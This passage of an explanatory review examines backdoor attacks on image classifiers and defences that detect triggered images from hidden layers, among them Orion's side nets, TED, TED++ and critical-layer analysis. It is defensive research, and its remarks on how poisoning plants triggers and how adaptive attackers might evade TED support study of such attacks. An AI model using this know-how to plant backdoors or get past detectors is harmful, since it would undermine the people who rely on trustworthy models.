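Huang and colleagues support their statement about retained features with heat maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that matter most for a prediction. They compare a clean image with a triggered one at successive depths. For the clean image, the important region narrows to the object in deeper layers. For the triggered image, the shallow maps highlight both the object and the trigger, and the deep maps highlight only the trigger.

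These maps support only part of what readers may take from the sentence. The object affects the shallow predictions, but so does the trigger, so the shallow layers are already responding to the trigger in some way. Two images are also very little evidence, and a heat map shows which parts of an image influence a prediction but not whether the prediction is right.

Huang and colleagues then plot accuracy at each side net for clean images of every class and for triggered images. Clean accuracy is already high in the shallow layers and rises steadily. Accuracy on triggered images starts very low and climbs steeply in the deep layers. This happens for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, including the three whose triggers cover the whole image.

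The second line shows how often the side net predicts the target class, so a low value means that the attack has not yet worked. It doesn't mean that the side net predicted the true class, because a side net that predicted "frog" for every triggered cat would produce the same low line. Only the label recovery experiment provides evidence about the true class.

### Scoring the disagreement

A clean image that is hard to classify can also get one label from an early classifier and another from the final one. Orion combines three scores to separate such images from triggered ones. Let F_i(x) be the list of class probabilities from the i-th classifier, P_i(x) its top label, and n the number of classifiers including the final one. Each score is a sum over the side nets, from i = 1 to n − 1.

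Consistency is the confusion score of Kaya and colleagues under a new name, the summed distance between each side net's probabilities and the final ones:

Φ_c(x) = Σ ‖F_i(x) − F_n(x)‖₁

Stability measures how sharply the answer turns between one classifier and the next, using the cosine of the angle between their probability lists:

Φ_s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(F_i(x), F_{i+1}(x)))

Determinacy adds up the confidence of those side nets whose label differs from the final one:

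Φ_d(x) = Σ max F_i(x), counting only the i for which P_i(x) ≠ P_n(x)

The outlier score is a weighted sum:

Φ(x) = Φ_c(x) + 2 Φ_s(x) + 6 Φ_d(x)

In an invented example, a network with two side nets classifies images as cat or dog. For a clean cat image, the side nets output (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1), and the final output is (0.95, 0.05). For a cat image with the trigger, the side nets output (0.8, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.4), and the final output is (0.05, 0.95).

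| Image | Consistency | Stability | Determinacy | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.043 + 0.002 = 0.045 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.09 + 0 ≈ 0.7 |
| Cat with trigger | 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6 | 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.46 | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | 2.6 + 0.92 + 8.4 ≈ 11.9 |

Determinacy contributes 8.4 of the 11.9 points. It also does the most to keep hard clean images from being mistaken for triggered ones. With ten classes, a side net with low confidence might give its wrong label a probability of only 0.2, which adds 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 to the total. A side net that gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 when the final label is "dog" adds 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. The confident early predictions that made early exits work so well against the white square therefore make triggered images detectable here.

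Huang and colleagues arrived at the weights 1, 2 and 6 by rescaling the three scores to have the same average on clean images, then counting consistency and determinacy twice as much as stability. These weights imply that, on clean images, the consistency score averages about four times the stability score and six times the determinacy score. In tests with BadNets on CIFAR-10, consistency was the best single score for distinguishing clean images from those with a trigger, and the combination of all three did better than any one alone.

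### How well the disagreement identifies triggered images

Orion flags an image if it scores higher than 95 percent of the clean reference images. Huang and colleagues used 500 clean and 500 triggered images in each test. They report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged images that carry a trigger) and recall (the share of triggered images that get flagged). The table compares Orion with the best of three other detectors, Spectre, SCAn and Beatrix, which all use features from the last layers.

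| F1 score, in percent | CIFAR-10, Orion | CIFAR-10, best other | GTSRB, Orion | GTSRB, best other | Tiny ImageNet, Orion | Tiny ImageNet, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 98.6 | 94.1 | 94.3 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 93.2 |
| Blended | 98.2 | 94.9 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| WaNet | 98.7 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 92.4 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| IAD | 98.9 | 92.5 | 93.4 | 91.7 | – | – |
| TaCT | 98.4 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 84.8 | – | – |
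| Feature attack | 96.1 | 10.2 | 90.3 | 38.2 | – | – |

Orion came first every time, but often by only a few points. Its lead was larger on the Feature attack, which makes triggered images hard to distinguish from clean ones in the last layers. The other detectors mostly missed this attack, but Orion could still detect it from how the predictions changed through the network. A triggered image that looks clean in the last layers may therefore still be detectable in earlier ones.

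The scores are lower on Tiny ImageNet, where the networks classify fewer than half of clean images correctly. Side nets trained on five images per class make many mistakes, so clean images often produce disagreement too.

Orion was tested on equal numbers of clean and triggered images, so its reported precision is higher than it would be in use. The reported figures imply two or three false alarms per 500 clean images for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and about 33 for the Feature attack. If only one image in 1,000 carried a trigger, Orion would raise between 5 and 66 false alarms for each triggered image it received.

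The detector does not need many clean images, though results vary by attack. With only 50 from CIFAR-10, F1 stayed between 93 and 97 percent for five of the attacks but fell to 48 percent for BadNets, because Orion missed two thirds of the triggered images. Huang and colleagues got the best results with four to six side nets. Side nets placed only in shallow layers do poorly on both clean and triggered images, while those placed only in deep layers match the network's final answer on both. The side nets add only about 0.2 million parameters to the VGG-16's 15.3 million, and checking an image takes an extra 1.7 milliseconds.

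### Recovering the true class

Detection needs only disagreement, so it can succeed even when no side net gives the right label. The stronger claim is that one can still tell from the shallow layers what the image shows. To test this, Huang and colleagues discard every side net whose label matches the final one and take the most common label among the rest, breaking ties by choosing the most confident label. For example, if five side nets output dog, cat, cat, dog and dog, and the final label is dog, the result is cat.

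On CIFAR-10, this recovered the true class for an average of about 80 percent of triggered images with BadNets, Blended and WaNet, and for most images with IAD and the Feature attack. With BadNets, the rate was similar across true classes.

The 80 percent is a good result for side nets trained on 500 images, and it is the best direct evidence in the paper for the claim about original features. WaNet is the most informative of the three because its trigger distorts the whole image. However, the rule relies on the final label being known to be wrong. It discards that label, so it can recover "cat" even when most side nets have already switched to "dog". It also pools answers from all depths, so the 80 percent can't be attributed to the shallowest side nets in particular.

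Recovery fell to about 20 percent with TaCT, an attack in which the patch changes the label only on images of one source class. The training data also includes patched images from certain other classes with their correct labels, so the network has to learn the combination of class and patch. Huang and colleagues suggest that this complicates the boundaries between classes and makes the shallow predictions more varied.

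A random choice among the nine remaining classes would be right 11 percent of the time, so 20 percent is low. Yet Orion detected TaCT with an F1 score of 98.4. The side nets' labels evidently differed from the final label almost every time, but were usually wrong too. This is the clearest evidence that early disagreement with the final label does not mean the true class can be read. The low accuracy is a little surprising, because a network that must check whether the image belongs to the source class before it applies the backdoor has to keep some record of that class. By the data processing inequality, the record must exist in every layer before the check. The side nets presumably failed to recover it because training on 500 clean images did not teach them the form it takes in triggered ones.

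### What a classifier can't learn from clean images

The main objection to reading these results as evidence of untouched shallow layers comes from how the side nets learn. Let h_j be the j-th feature that a side net receives, w_kj the weight that connects it to class k, and p_k the probability that the side net gives that class. For the usual loss, −log p of the correct class, the gradient is

∂loss/∂w_kj = (p_k − y_k) h_j

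where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each training step changes the weight in proportion to this gradient. If h_j is zero for an image, the gradient is zero, however wrong the prediction was. A feature that responds only to the trigger is zero on every clean image, so training on clean images never changes its weights.

In a simple example, a layer has three features, h₁, h₂ and h₃. The first responds to cats, the second to dogs and the third only to the white square. A clean cat gives (3, 0, 0) and a clean dog (0, 3, 0). Training the side net on clean images might produce the cat score h₁ − h₂ and the dog score h₂ − h₁, with the weights on h₃ still at their starting value, say zero. A cat with the square gives (3, 0, 5). Its scores are 3 for "cat" and −3 for "dog", the same as without the square, and the side net gives "cat" a probability above 99 percent.

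Yet the square is clearly visible in this layer. The network itself learned from images that carried the trigger, so its later layers may multiply h₃ by 2 and add the result to the dog score. That gives −3 + 10 = 7 for "dog" against 3 for "cat", and the attack succeeds. An observer who had only the side net would correctly say that the layer retains the cat. They might also say that the backdoor acts later, but that is true only of its effect on the label.

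In practice, starting weights are small random numbers, so a strong trigger feature shifts the scores a little in a random direction, with no systematic preference for the target class. The argument also holds when features are not exactly zero. An early filter responds to any bright edge, including the edges of the white square, so the side net learns weights for it. But it learns them from ordinary photographs, in which a bright corner doesn't indicate a dog.

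A side net trained on a small clean set learns even less. If a layer has 256 feature maps, each shrunk to 4 × 4, its side net receives 4,096 numbers per image. Plain gradient descent changes a class's weights only by adding multiples of the feature lists that occur in training, so 500 images provide at most 500 independent directions out of 4,096. This count is only a rough guide, because Huang and colleagues altered the images at random during training, which adds some directions, and their optimiser adjusts each weight's step separately. But much of a trigger's effect on a layer can easily lie in directions the side net has learned nothing about.

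This probably explains another of their results. They tested a network whose maker had adjusted it so that one particular set of side nets agreed with the final label on triggered images. Orion's F1 score was 6.7 percent with those side nets and 97.2 percent with side nets that the defender had trained separately on other clean images. Both sets read the same layers and were trained on clean data. Where clean images don't determine the weights, two side nets can have quite different ones, and adjusting the network to fit the first set doesn't control the output of the second. A side net's answer therefore depends on the side net as well as the layer it reads.

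### How the argument applies to the two experiments

If a classifier trained on clean images correctly labels an image that carries a trigger, the layer still contains the features of the true class, in a form similar to that in clean images. This is enough to justify label recovery, but it doesn't show that the trigger has no effect on the layer's output.

A wrong answer is more informative, because a clean-trained classifier has no learned link from a trigger-only feature to the target class. If it labels most cats with a square "dog", the layer's output for them must resemble its output for real dogs, at least in the features the classifier uses. Orion's deep side nets were trained without triggers, and the share of triggered images they assigned to the target class rose steeply with depth. The later layers of those networks therefore turned the trigger into something that looks like ordinary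 evidence for the target class, which the shallow layers had not yet done.

Kaya and colleagues don't report whether they included images with the white square when they trained the VGG-16's internal classifiers. If all the training images were clean, the 87 percent at the fourth classifier is little evidence of whether the trigger registers there, and the drop to 38 percent at the sixth must come from a change in the features that represent the classes. If some carried the square and the label "dog", the fourth classifier could have learned the link and apparently did not, which would be good evidence that the trigger is hard to read at that depth. The drop at the sixth could then be due to that classifier's own training. Research that deliberately trains shallow classifiers on triggered images settles this better than a guess about the original set-up.

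### Do triggers have features of their own?

The argument is strongest when a trigger activates features that clean images do not. Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, give some evidence that this happens in ordinary supervised training. They took a backdoored ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 whose trigger boosts certain frequencies in the image, and removed units near the output, starting with those least active on clean images. After they had removed about 240 units, the attack success rate had fallen to zero, with an acceptable loss of clean accuracy. So the backdoor depended on units that are barely active on average for clean images, though their activation may not be exactly zero. The test did not cover shallow layers.

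*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) tests the weights that link such features to the target class. It feeds lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 directly into the network's final classifier, in place of features from an image. In a backdoored network, the target class tends to receive the highest average probability. The random numbers contain neither an object nor a trigger, so this higher probability must come from the classifier's weights. If this holds generally, a new classifier fitted to clean images lacks the weights that hold much of the backdoor.

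There is also contrary evidence. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, froze everything in a backdoored ResNet-18 except the final linear classifier and trained that classifier further on 1,000 clean CIFAR-10 images. This lowered the attack success rate below 5 percent for three kinds of trigger when at least 10 percent of the original training images had carried the trigger, but it did not help when only 1 percent had.

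| Attack (1 percent of training images with the trigger) | Original network | Final classifier trained further | New classifier, whole network trained further |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| Blended | 98% | 99% | 61% |
| SSBA (a hidden pattern specific to each image) | 80% | 82% | 21% |
| Label-consistent (trigger only on images that already belong to the target class) | 99% | 100% | 90% |

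Min and colleagues attribute the difference to the features. In a two-dimensional map of the last layer's output, triggered images formed their own group when they had been common in training, but lay among clean images of the target class when they had been rare. In the rare case, a classifier needs no special link between the trigger and the target class. If it has learned to recognise dogs from clean images, it will also label the triggered cats "dog", because their features at that layer resemble those of dogs.

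The middle column alone doesn't prove this, because the classifier apparently started from its old weights. By the gradient formula, further training on clean images would not change any weights on trigger-only features. The last column is better evidence, because there the classifier started again from random weights and saw only clean images. It still assigned the target class to 61 percent of triggered images with Blended and 90 percent with the label-consistent attack, even though the rest of the network could also change.

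Li and colleagues report the only comparable figures at several depths, but they used a different kind of training, contrastive learning. It uses no labels, and trains the network to produce similar features for altered copies of the same image and dissimilar features for different images. Researchers then fit a classifier to those features. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a ResNet-18 trained this way, cut the network off at four depths and fitted a classifier for the ordinary task at each.

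| Where the network was cut | Clean accuracy | Triggered images given the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Second stage, first block | 64.5% | 15.2% |
| Third stage, second block | 72.1% | 54.2% |
| Fourth stage, first block | 79.3% | 82.3% |
| Fourth stage, second block | 83.1% | 86.4% |

These classifiers were trained on the ordinary task, but at the deeper cuts they still assigned most triggered images to the target class. A classifier can therefore sometimes respond to a trigger it was not trained on. In this network, the trigger shares features with the target class, because an attacker has no other way to connect the two without labels. When Li and colleagues removed quiet units from networks of this kind, they had to remove almost all of them before the attack stopped working.

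The low figure at the shallowest cut, 15 percent, is more informative than the corresponding figure in Orion. The deeper classifiers show that a classifier trained on clean images can respond to this trigger, so the low figure is evidence that the trigger only weakly resembles the target class in the early layers. The resemblance grows with depth, as does clean accuracy. The shallow layers may still contain the trigger in a form that is not yet related to the target class.

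### Training an early exit to give the target class

All these experiments take the backdoored network as the attacker made it. *EarlyExodus* (Douch, Abid and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the training, for defenders whose training images may already include triggered ones. It builds early exits into the network and trains them with an objective that pushes the early and final answers to differ on triggered images. The early exit is meant to give the attacker's target class and the final exit the true class, so the disagreement also reveals which label the attacker was aiming for.

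EarlyExodus reverses the pattern in the white-square experiment, where early answers were right and the final one was wrong. Its early exit learns the backdoor, and the deep layers remain free of it. Douch and colleagues tested the method with LeNet-5, ResNet-32 and GhostNet, a compact network for small devices, on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The average success rate of seven recent attacks at the final exit fell to about 3 percent, and accuracy on clean images dropped by less than 2 percent.

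A backdoor is easy to plant, and easy for an early exit to learn, because a trigger is simpler to recognise than an object such as a cat. Li and colleagues found that in supervised training the loss on triggered images falls much faster than the loss on clean ones, in some cases to nearly zero within the first few passes through the data. An exit with only a few layers beneath it may learn to recognise triggers long before it can recognise objects.

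EarlyExodus trains the exits and the backbone for this purpose, so its success does not show where the trigger becomes readable in an ordinary backdoored network. It does show that a shallow layer can connect a trigger to the target class, so the late takeover is not due to an inherent limit of shallow layers. In the networks of Kaya and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues, the true class prevailed early on because of what the layers and the attached classifiers had learned to do with the image.

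## Distances in hidden layers: when a triggered image leaves its true class

An attached classifier's answer depends partly on its training, as the two sets of side nets in the Orion tests showed. Researchers can avoid this by comparing features directly. They run a triggered image and some clean images through the network and measure which clean images the triggered one is closest to at each layer. In most of these comparisons, the triggered image stays away from the target class until well past the middle of the network. The comparisons provide much less evidence about how long it stays close to its true class, and one method could still identify the true class in the last layer before the output.

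### Ranking the nearest clean images

Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, built TED, a detector that compares new images with clean ones. The defender needs m clean images of each of the c classes. The network first predicts a class for the new image. At each layer, TED then sorts the c × m clean images by Euclidean distance from the new image and records the position K of the first one that belongs to the predicted class. The sequence K₁, K₂, …, K_N over the N layers is the image's path through the network. Like prediction depth, TED uses nearest neighbours, but it records how near the predicted class is at every layer rather than only the layer where the prediction settles.

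TED uses positions because distances in different layers aren't comparable. A distance of 10 may be small in a layer with 16,000 numbers and large in one with 500.

In an invented example, a network has five layers and ten classes, and the defender has 20 clean images per class. The network labels both the following images "dog".

| Position of the nearest clean dog | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
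|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean dog | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat with the trigger | 9 | 13 | 24 | 31 | 1 |

At layer 1, both positions are close to chance. If the 20 dogs were scattered at random among the 200 images, the first would come at position 201/21 ≈ 9.6 on average. By layer 3, the network has begun to group the classes, and the clean dog's second-nearest neighbour is another dog, but the triggered cat has 23 images of other classes closer to it than any dog. At layer 5, the triggered cat's nearest neighbour is a dog, which fits the label. In slides on the method, Mo and colleagues call the clean image's path stable and the triggered image's path bumpy.

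To detect triggered images, TED applies principal component analysis to the paths of the clean images, which finds the main ways those paths vary. It flags a new image if its path does not fit this pattern of variation. The defender sets the small share of clean images that the detector may reject.

Mo and colleagues tested TED on SSDT, an attack they designed to be hard to detect. SSDT works only on images of one source class, and a second network generates a different trigger for each image. On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, TED detected every triggered source-class image and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of clean images. Its accuracy mostly stayed above 90 percent with only a random selection of the convolutional layers, so the difference between the paths is not confined to one or two layers. The clean paths also look similar across classes. A detector fitted to ten ImageNet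 classes worked nearly as well on ten others.

### Triggered images that keep their label

Mo and colleagues attribute the bumpy path to shallow features "such as shape and texture", which a triggered image shares with its original class and which place it near clean images of that class at first. This is close to Orion's claim about original features, but TED's ranks don't show that it is true. K measures how near the image is to the predicted class, which is the target class when the attack succeeds. A high K means that images of other classes are nearer, but those images need not belong to the true class. In the example, the 23 images closer to the triggered cat at layer 3 could all be frogs.

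SSDT provides better evidence because images from outside the source class can carry a trigger and still get their correct label. Since their predicted class is their true class, K measures how near they are to it.

| Share of images flagged | Digits | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, by TED | 5.0% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| Images with an inactive trigger, by TED | 1.3% | 4.0% | 0.9% |
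| Clean images, by Beatrix | 4.6% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Images with an inactive trigger, by Beatrix | 4.3% | 46.7% | 62.6% |

TED flagged images with an inactive trigger no more often than clean ones, so these images evidently stayed about as close to their true class as clean images do throughout the network. Yet Beatrix, which compares correlations among features, flagged about half of them on CIFAR-10 and more on GTSRB. The trigger therefore changed the features noticeably without moving the images away from their class. Whether these layers retain the original features depends on whether one measures closeness to the true class or correlations among features.

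The attacker trained the network on images like these with their correct labels, so it learned to keep them in their true class. But the result probably also applies to how the early layers treat source-class images. As with TaCT, the network has to detect the source class first, and until then it has little basis for treating the two groups differently. This argument doesn't apply to a backdoor that works on every class, because such a backdoor doesn't need to detect a source class.

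### Why a triggered image can be far away and still rank first

*TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mapped clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images in two dimensions at four layers of a ResNet-18 backdoored with the Trojan attack. At the earliest of these layers, all the images lay together. At the second, the triggered images began to drift out of the region that the clean images occupied. At the third, most of them were outside it, although their nearest neighbour was still a clean image of the target class. At the last, clean and triggered images had converged again.

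Mo and colleagues describe a triggered image as moving from the neighbourhood of its true class to that of the target class. In the maps of Le and colleagues, however, the image lies in some layers in a region with hardly any ordinary images. They also observed that clean images of different classes lie fairly close to one another in the hidden layers, and that only triggered images are far away. If this pattern is typical, a triggered image leaves its true class some layers before it reaches the target class. But the maps show only one attack on one network, and reducing thousands of dimensions to two can distort distances.

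TED misses the drift because a rank records only which clean image is nearest, however far away it is. Suppose the features of clean images all lie on a flat sheet, and a triggered image sits at height H above it. If a clean image is at distance a from the point directly below, its squared distance from the triggered image is

a² + H²

H² is the same for every clean image, so it doesn't change their order. If the nearest dog has a = 3 and the nearest cat has a = 4, their distances are 3 and 4 when H is 0, and about 12.4 and 12.6 when H is 12. A dog is nearest in both cases, and K is 1.

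High dimensions also make ranks less reliable because distances between unrelated points become nearly equal. If each image's features were d independent numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, the squared distance between two images would average 2d with a standard deviation of √(8d). The relative spread would then be √(2/d), which is 100 percent for two dimensions and 1.4 percent for 10,000. Real features are far from independent, so the effect is weaker. But when an image is far from all the clean ones, a very small difference in distance may determine which of them is its nearest neighbour, especially if the defender has only a few clean images.

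### Adding a limit on distance

TED++ keeps the ranks but also checks the distance. For each class, it takes the clean images closest to the new image (Le and colleagues use half of the class's clean images, rounded up, so three out of five) and finds the largest distance between any two of them. The largest of these values over all classes is the radius τ for that layer. Le and colleagues call the points within τ of a class's clean region a tube. If the nearest clean image of the predicted class is further than τ from the new image, TED++ replaces the rank with the worst possible one, the total number of clean images.

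In the sheet example, suppose the three nearest dogs are at most 5 apart and the images chosen from other classes are closer together than that. Then τ is 5. The triggered image is 12.4 from the nearest dog, which is greater than τ, so with ten classes of five images each, its rank changes from 1 to 50.

The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image gets a higher outlier score than a random clean one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

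| Attack (CIFAR-10, five clean images per class) | TED | TED++ |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Ada-Patch | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Ada-Blend | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| WaNet | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Trojan | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| IAD | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| TaCT | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| SSDT | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.97 |

TED++ is better than TED on average but worse against Blended and WaNet. It also needs fewer clean images. With two per class, its average fell only to 0.95, while TED's fell to 0.69.

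The limit on distance helped most against TaCT, Trojan and Ada-Blend, where it raised the AUROC by about 0.31. In those networks, many triggered images must have been close to the target class by rank but far from it by distance. For TaCT, this may help explain why the side nets in the Orion tests mostly failed to recover the true class, since a classifier trained only on ordinary images has little basis for classifying images in a region that contains no ordinary ones. The link is tentative because TED++ checks only the distance to the target class, and the two experiments used different networks.

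Ada-Patch and Ada-Blend were designed to make clean and triggered images hard to tell apart by their features. Le and colleagues still found that the two groups were separate in most layers.

An attacker who knows how TED works may be able to change the path. Mo and colleagues tried several attacks designed to evade TED, and none succeeded without ruining the network's accuracy on one class. But *TED-LaST* (2025) describes TED as potentially vulnerable to attackers who adapt to it, and proposes a strengthened version. Planting a backdoor therefore commonly produces a bumpy path, but an attacker can probably avoid this.

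### The critical layer

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and Li (2023), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis*, compare directions instead of distances. At each layer they average the features of clean target-class images, which gives a centroid â. For an image with features a, they compute the cosine similarity:

cos(a, â) = (a · â) / (‖a‖ ‖â‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Jebreel and colleagues then follow two groups of images that the network labels with the target class: clean images that really belong to it and images with a trigger.

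The gap between the groups generally widened with depth. In the second half of the network, the clean images turned towards the centroid first, and the triggered ones followed a few layers later, once the trigger took effect. Jebreel and colleagues call the layer with the widest gap the critical layer. They found this pattern for six attacks, with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 (a compact network for phones) on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

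A defender can't measure the gap without triggered images, but can estimate the critical layer from clean ones. The method looks for the layer in the second half of the network where the clean images' average similarity to their centroid rises most. If the averages are 0.50, 0.55, 0.80 and 0.90, it picks the third layer. The critical layer was this one or one of the two before it, except for WaNet on MobileNetV2 and GTSRB. The detector adds up an image's similarities over these three layers and flags the image if the total is more than 2.5 standard deviations below the clean average.

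Tests on one layer at a time show that the range of useful layers can be narrow. The table gives the share of triggered images detected in a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 while wrongly flagging at most 2.3 percent of clean images.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 69 | 98 | 60 | 0 |
| IAD (%) | 19 | 34 | 6 | 30 | 61 | 79 | 89 | 100 | 99 | 2 |

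WaNet's zeros in the first six layers and at layer 10 have different causes. In the first six, the features of different classes point in much the same direction, so a warped cat is about as similar to the average dog as many real dogs are. The zeros there don't show that those layers represent it as a cat. At layer 10, the network has turned the warped cat's features so far towards those of dogs that the two can no longer be told apart by this measure. The detector works only in the layers between, where the classes have separated but the trigger has not yet fully taken effect.

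The last layer is therefore often a poor place to detect triggered images, although many detectors rely on it. The final classifier gives triggered images and clean images of the target class the same label, so their features there must be similar in the ways that determine the label. With BadNets on GTSRB, the detector caught 1.3 percent of triggered images using the features just before the fully connected layers, and 99.99 percent using the layers it had selected. Two other detectors improved from 0.3 to 96 percent and from 46 to 86 percent when they used the selected layers. Jebreel and colleagues recommend using such layers in existing methods in a 2024 extended abstract.

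These results also depend on the distance measure. Against the IAD attack on CIFAR-10, with the threshold at two standard deviations, cosine similarity detected 99.8 percent of triggered images and Euclidean distance detected 70.8 percent, each with about 4 to 5 percent false alarms. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that the direction of the features matters more than their size. At a given layer, triggered images may therefore seem to have merged with the target class by one measure but still be distinguishable from it by another.

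### Identifying the true class in the deep layers

TED, TED++ and the critical-layer method measure how close a triggered image is to its predicted class. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Li, Xiang and colleagues instead look for the image's true class in layers near the output.

Their method starts after another detector has found the backdoor, identified the target class and estimated the trigger. The estimate may look quite different from the real trigger, but Li and colleagues expect both to activate the same units in deep layers. They proceed as follows:

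1. They add the estimated trigger to 100 clean images of each class other than the target class. They leave 100 images of the target class unchanged.
2. They run all of these through the frozen network and record the features at one deep layer.
3. For each class, they fit a probability distribution to its features, made up of one or more bell curves in many dimensions.
4. When the network gives a new image w the target class, they find the class whose distribution fits the image's features best:

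ĉ = argmax_c P(f_L(w) | θ_c)

Here f_L(w) denotes the features of w at layer L, and θ_c the parameters of class c's distribution. If ĉ is the target class, the method accepts the label. Otherwise it treats the image as carrying a trigger and ĉ as its true class. For example, if the network answers "truck" but the features fit "cat with trigger" best, the method classifies the image as a cat.

In 2021, Li and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, with trucks as the target class. Each attack used one of three triggers: a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image, a single bright pixel or a white 3 × 3 square. They tested two versions of each attack, one with triggered images of aeroplanes only and one with triggered images from all nine classes other than trucks. The table gives the share of triggered images for which the method found the true class.

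| Layer | Chessboard, aeroplanes only | Chessboard, nine classes | Single pixel, nine classes | White square, nine classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Last convolution | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Second from last | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Third from last | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Fourth from last | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The columns with nine classes are the better test, because when every triggered image shows an aeroplane, a method that happens to favour aeroplanes will look accurate. Random guessing among nine classes would be right 11 percent of the time, and every figure in those columns is well above that.

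The final classifier labeled about 95 percent or more of the triggered images "truck." Its input comes directly from the penultimate layer, whose features could still be used to identify the true class of most of those images. In these networks, information about the true class is therefore not limited to the shallow layers.

The accuracies fall towards the shallower layers, but the output of a whole residual block can't hold less information about the true class than the penultimate layer does, because everything that reaches the penultimate layer from the image has passed through that output. The output of a single convolution inside a block may hold less, because each block adds its input to its result, so information can bypass the convolution. Part of the fall may also reflect how hard the class is to extract, since linear probes on clean images usually do worse at shallower layers too.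 Li and colleagues also averaged the convolutional features down to the size of the penultimate layer, which may have put the shallower layers at a disadvantage, as pooling did in Alain and Bengio's probes. The earliest layer Li and colleagues tested was the fourth convolution from the end, so they didn't measure the shallow layers.

### Why deep layers can hold two answers

These findings seem to contradict the results from the internal classifiers, which increasingly predicted the target class in the deep layers, and from the critical-layer method, which found almost no difference at the end of the network. An invented example with three features shows how all these results can be correct. In it, clean trucks give (10, 0, 0), cats with the trigger give (10, 1, 0) and dogs with the trigger give (10, 0, 1). A classifier trained on clean images has learned to associate a large first number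 with "truck", so it labels all three groups "truck". The cosine similarity between a triggered cat and the truck centroid is 10/√101 ≈ 0.995, so they point in almost the same direction. But anyone who has seen examples with the trigger can use the second and third numbers to tell the cats from the dogs perfectly.

Li and colleagues fitted their distributions to images that carried the estimated trigger, grouped by true class. The side nets in the Orion tests were trained only on clean images, so a change in their prediction from "cat" to "dog" doesn't show that the network has lost the cat's features.

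Nothing in ordinary training would make the network erase traces of the true class. The loss on a triggered image falls as the target class's score rises above the others, whatever else the layer contains, as long as the final classifier ignores it. Traces of the true class can therefore remain, just as the colour of an apple remained in AlexNet's final scores. They are retained only in the sense that they can be read from the layer. The network's answer on these images was wrong because it did not depend on the true class.

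The practical advantage of shallower layers is that a defender can read them without knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues needed an estimate of the trigger, and their accuracy varied with the images. It was 94 to 98 percent on handwritten digits, 69 to 80 percent on pictures of clothing, and 55 to 72 percent on photographs of 20 public figures, with only five clean images per person.

### How far to trust the detection figures

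Detection rates in this field are often close to perfect, but the tests behind them give some reason for doubt. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73 percent of the defences were tested on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, while about 20 percent of the papers used the full ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. Most tests used simple, visible patches as triggers. Researchers rarely tested defences against attacks that leave the training labels correct, and hardly ever against attackers who knew about the defence.

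Abad and colleagues then ran over 3,000 experiments with more than a dozen defences, five attacks and four kinds of network. The defences' performance varied a great deal with the set-up, and good results on easy images did not carry over to harder ones.

The distance methods are better tested than most in some respects. Mo and colleagues and Jebreel and colleagues both tried attacks aimed at their own detectors, and Mo and colleagues also tested on 100 ImageNet classes, but Li and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the defence. The results for these methods, too, get worse on harder images. On the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, TED++ had an average AUROC of 0.89 over four attacks, and TED had 0.69. On CIFAR-10, TED++ averaged 0.97 over nine attacks.

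The figures for TED also disagree between papers. Mo and colleagues report that it caught 95 percent of TaCT's triggered images on CIFAR-10 and wrongly flagged 0.75 percent of clean ones, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.94. Le and colleagues, whose team overlaps with theirs, measured an AUROC of 0.74 for the same detector and attack with 20 clean images per class. Differences in the networks or the number of clean images may explain the gap, but reading either paper alone would give a misleading idea of how reliable TED is.

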